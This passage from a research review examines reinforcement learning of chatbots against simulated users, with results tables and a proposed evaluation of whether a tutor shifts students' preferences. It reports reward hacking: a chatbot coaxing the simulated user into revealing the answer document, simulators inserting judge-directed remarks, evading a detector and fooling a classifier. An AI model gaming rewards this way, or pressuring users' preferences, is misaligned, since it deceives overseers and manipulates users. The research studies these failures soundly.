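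The bound holds for one fixed chatbot, and $\delta_i$ depends on the conversations that chatbot has. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the chatbot, favouring changes that make the simulated user respond better than a person would. A simulator that was accurate with the untrained chatbot can therefore become inaccurate during training. Suh and colleagues say their fine-tuned simulated user also has this limitation.

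In the experiments, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to edit documents and tutor students in maths. The editing score measures overlap with a finished document.

| Training | Editing score | Tokens per editing conversation | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 2,470 | 82.3% |
| Fixed conversation logs | 33.8 | 3,090 | 85.0% |
| Simulated user, prompted only | 26.1 | 4,000 | 89.3% |
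| Simulated user, fine-tuned | 34.6 | 2,270 | 91.5% |

After training with the prompted user, the chatbot was clearly worse at editing than before and wrote about 60% more. Wang, Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the user accepting bad work and giving away the correct answer. This is plausible because the simulated user's prompt contained the finished document, so the chatbot could raise its score by getting the user to reveal passages from it. Editing did not get worse when the user was fine-tuned. In maths, the difference in results between the two users was within the variation between runs.

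The repair looks better than it is because the same third model, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, played the user in both the "human" conversations for fine-tuning and the final test. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot does better when its training user resembles its test user, but it doesn't test whether either one resembles a person.

### Rewarding the simulator for passing as human

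Fine-tuning teaches a simulator to reproduce particular messages, although a person could have said many other things at the same point. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, instead show a judge model the real user's message and the simulator's, together with the user's earlier messages. The judge gives a score $s$ from 1 (the real message is surely the human one) to 7 (the simulator's is), and the simulator earns

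$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

This reward is capped because the simulator hacked it in early experiments by producing messages that the judge scored as more human than the human's. With the cap, any score of 5 or above gets the same reward of 0.67.

They then asked 360 people to pick the real message, a test in which a perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time. On chatbot conversations, people chose the simulator's message 49% of the time after fine-tuning alone and 57% after the extra training. The extra training may have made the simulator sound slightly more like what people expect of a user than real users do. On Reddit discussions, the extra training did help, raising the figure from 41% to 50%.

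These tests evaluate one message at a time in conversations that real people had. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did not train a chatbot against the simulator, so its effect on simulator hacking is unknown.

Any simulator trained with a reward can game that reward. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that simulators in a social role-play added remarks to the dialogue that were aimed at the judge, such as a claim that the relationship score should be perfect. Adding a detector and a penalty cut the detected rate from 20–25% to nearly zero, though simulators could also lower that rate by evading the detector. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), a simulator learned to fool a classifier that separated real from simulated conversations. When the researchers trained the classifier only once, the simulator became less natural. Retraining the classifier as the simulator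 trained prevented this, much as retraining a classifier kept replies short in Wiliński and colleagues' experiment.

### Users who withhold and change their minds

Phan and colleagues trained their simulator, MIMESIS, to be difficult in realistic ways. It first learned from human conversations, including some in which users had written down why they sent each message. It then practised 13 behaviours found in those notes, such as hiding its standard for judging an answer, gradually changing its demands and refusing to clarify. Training rewarded it for using a behaviour at a suitable moment and sounding natural, and penalised it for describing the behaviour instead of showing it.

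One agent trained against the frozen 9-billion-parameter MIMESIS simulator and another against GPT-5.5. Both were then tested in eight environments with nine user models that neither had encountered in training. The MIMESIS-trained agent scored higher with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for the other agent. A further method used the simulator's private reasoning to write coaching notes on the agent's replies. Training then gave more weight to the words the agent would have been more likely to use if given the notes. This raised the average to 31.1.

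The agent improved with nine simulated users it hadn't trained with, which is good evidence that it learned more than MIMESIS's quirks. But the comparison includes no untrained agent, so it can't show whether training with GPT-5.5 made the agent worse or just improved it less. Phan and colleagues also didn't test the trained agents with people, and the nine simulators may share flaws, such as being too patient.

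### Would a consistent student keep its preference?

Abdulhai and colleagues trained simulated users to stay in character, which seems the natural fix for a student who gives up stories as soon as the tutor offers a model plant. The training made simulated students more consistent. It also raised consistency by 37.6% for simulated therapy patients, who otherwise tended to be "cured" within a few turns, and by 58.5% for simulated users in open conversation. They kept the teacher, therapist or conversation partner fixed, so there was no trained chatbot to evaluate.

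Even if the simulated student never contradicts its description, training would push the tutor chatbot toward whatever still earns reward, such as suggesting a hands-on activity that the student politely cheers. Too much consistency could also cause problems, because a student that repeats its love of stories in every message is easy to classify, and the tutor would never learn to draw out someone who hasn't thought about how they like to learn.

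A proper test would train one tutor against the ordinary student and another against the consistent one, both with a reward for certainty. Reusing an already trained tutor would show only that the consistent student resists the tactics that tutor had learned. Each student would state its preference before and after the lesson, in a copy of the conversation that the tutor never sees. An untrained tutor would teach a comparable group, to show how many students change their preference without any pressure.

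When asked privately, a student simulated by a language model may repeat its prompt, which still describes a student who likes stories, even after going along with the tutor for ten turns. The researchers would therefore have to compare the private answer with what the student said and chose during the lesson. They would then repeat the test with students simulated by other model families, and finally with people, whose answers don't depend on a prompt. They would need about 200 story-lovers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in switching from 10% to 20%. Asking again some weeks later would help distinguish a lasting change from politeness.

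Earlier studies have done parts of this. Zeng, Suh, Phan and their colleagues tested trained agents with unfamiliar simulators, but they measured task success or the quality of replies, not whether users' preferences changed. Abdulhai and colleagues did track beliefs during a conversation. They had a model answer questions about the simulated user from the dialogue so far, then compared the answers with the user's description. For simulated students, their automatic judge agreed with human raters on this measure 72% of the time, compared with 90% when it checked single lines against the description. Suh and colleagues also included human participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues measured people's political opinions before and after a conversation. None of these studies tested a chatbot trained with a certainty reward, so we still don't know how well a consistent simulated student, or a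 real one, would resist such a tutor.
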